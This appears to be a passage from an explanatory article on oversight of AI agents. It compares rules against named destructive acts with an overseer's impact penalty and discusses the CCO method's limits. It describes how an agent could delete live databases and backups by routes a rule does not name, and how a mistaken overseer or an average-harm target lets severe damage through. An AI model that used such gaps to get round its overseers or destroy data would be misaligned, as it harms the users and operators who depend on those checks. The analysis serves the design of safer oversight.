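Training against named acts and measuring impact in general fail in different situations. Suppose an overseer scores a company's ability to run its tests, serve its customers and restore yesterday's data, each from 0 to 10. If the agent does nothing, every score is 10, and the penalty is the total drop from there. Deleting a test copy of the database lowers the first score to 6, a penalty of 4. Deleting the live database and its backups lowers the other two scores to 0, a penalty of 20. The penalty is the same whether the agent uses a delete command, calls the cloud provider or overwrites the data with an empty file.

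A model trained to avoid delete commands might still use the other two routes, or cause harm that involves no deletion, such as stopping everyone's evaluations. Training on more examples would cover more cases, but the shop experiment shows that a model can follow a rule perfectly with familiar tools and break it with new ones.

The general measure fails if the overseer misunderstands the situation. If the overseer mistakes the live database for the test copy, it assigns a penalty of 4 and the agent may go ahead. A rule to ask before any deletion would apply to both databases, so the agent would have to ask even if it and the overseer had both confused the two. The rule also allows a deletion that the user wants, because the agent can ask once and then proceed. The penalty of 20 would remain after the user agreed, unless the overseer took that agreement into account.

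Like any limit on average harm, CCO's guarantee also allows rare but severe damage. An agent that destroys one production database in 10,000 steps, and does no other harm, easily meets a target of 0.1 per cent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore presents the method as a complement to monitoring individual actions.

A designer can use both approaches, since CCO accepts any score. One overseer could assign a high score to every tool that Kovalenko and Redchych would label destructive, while others estimate the wider consequences. A separate program could require a person's approval for those tools, whatever the value of λ. But an agent that can write and run its own programs doesn't need a tool labelled "delete" to delete something, so an overseer would have to recognise the deletion in the agent's program before the agent ran it.
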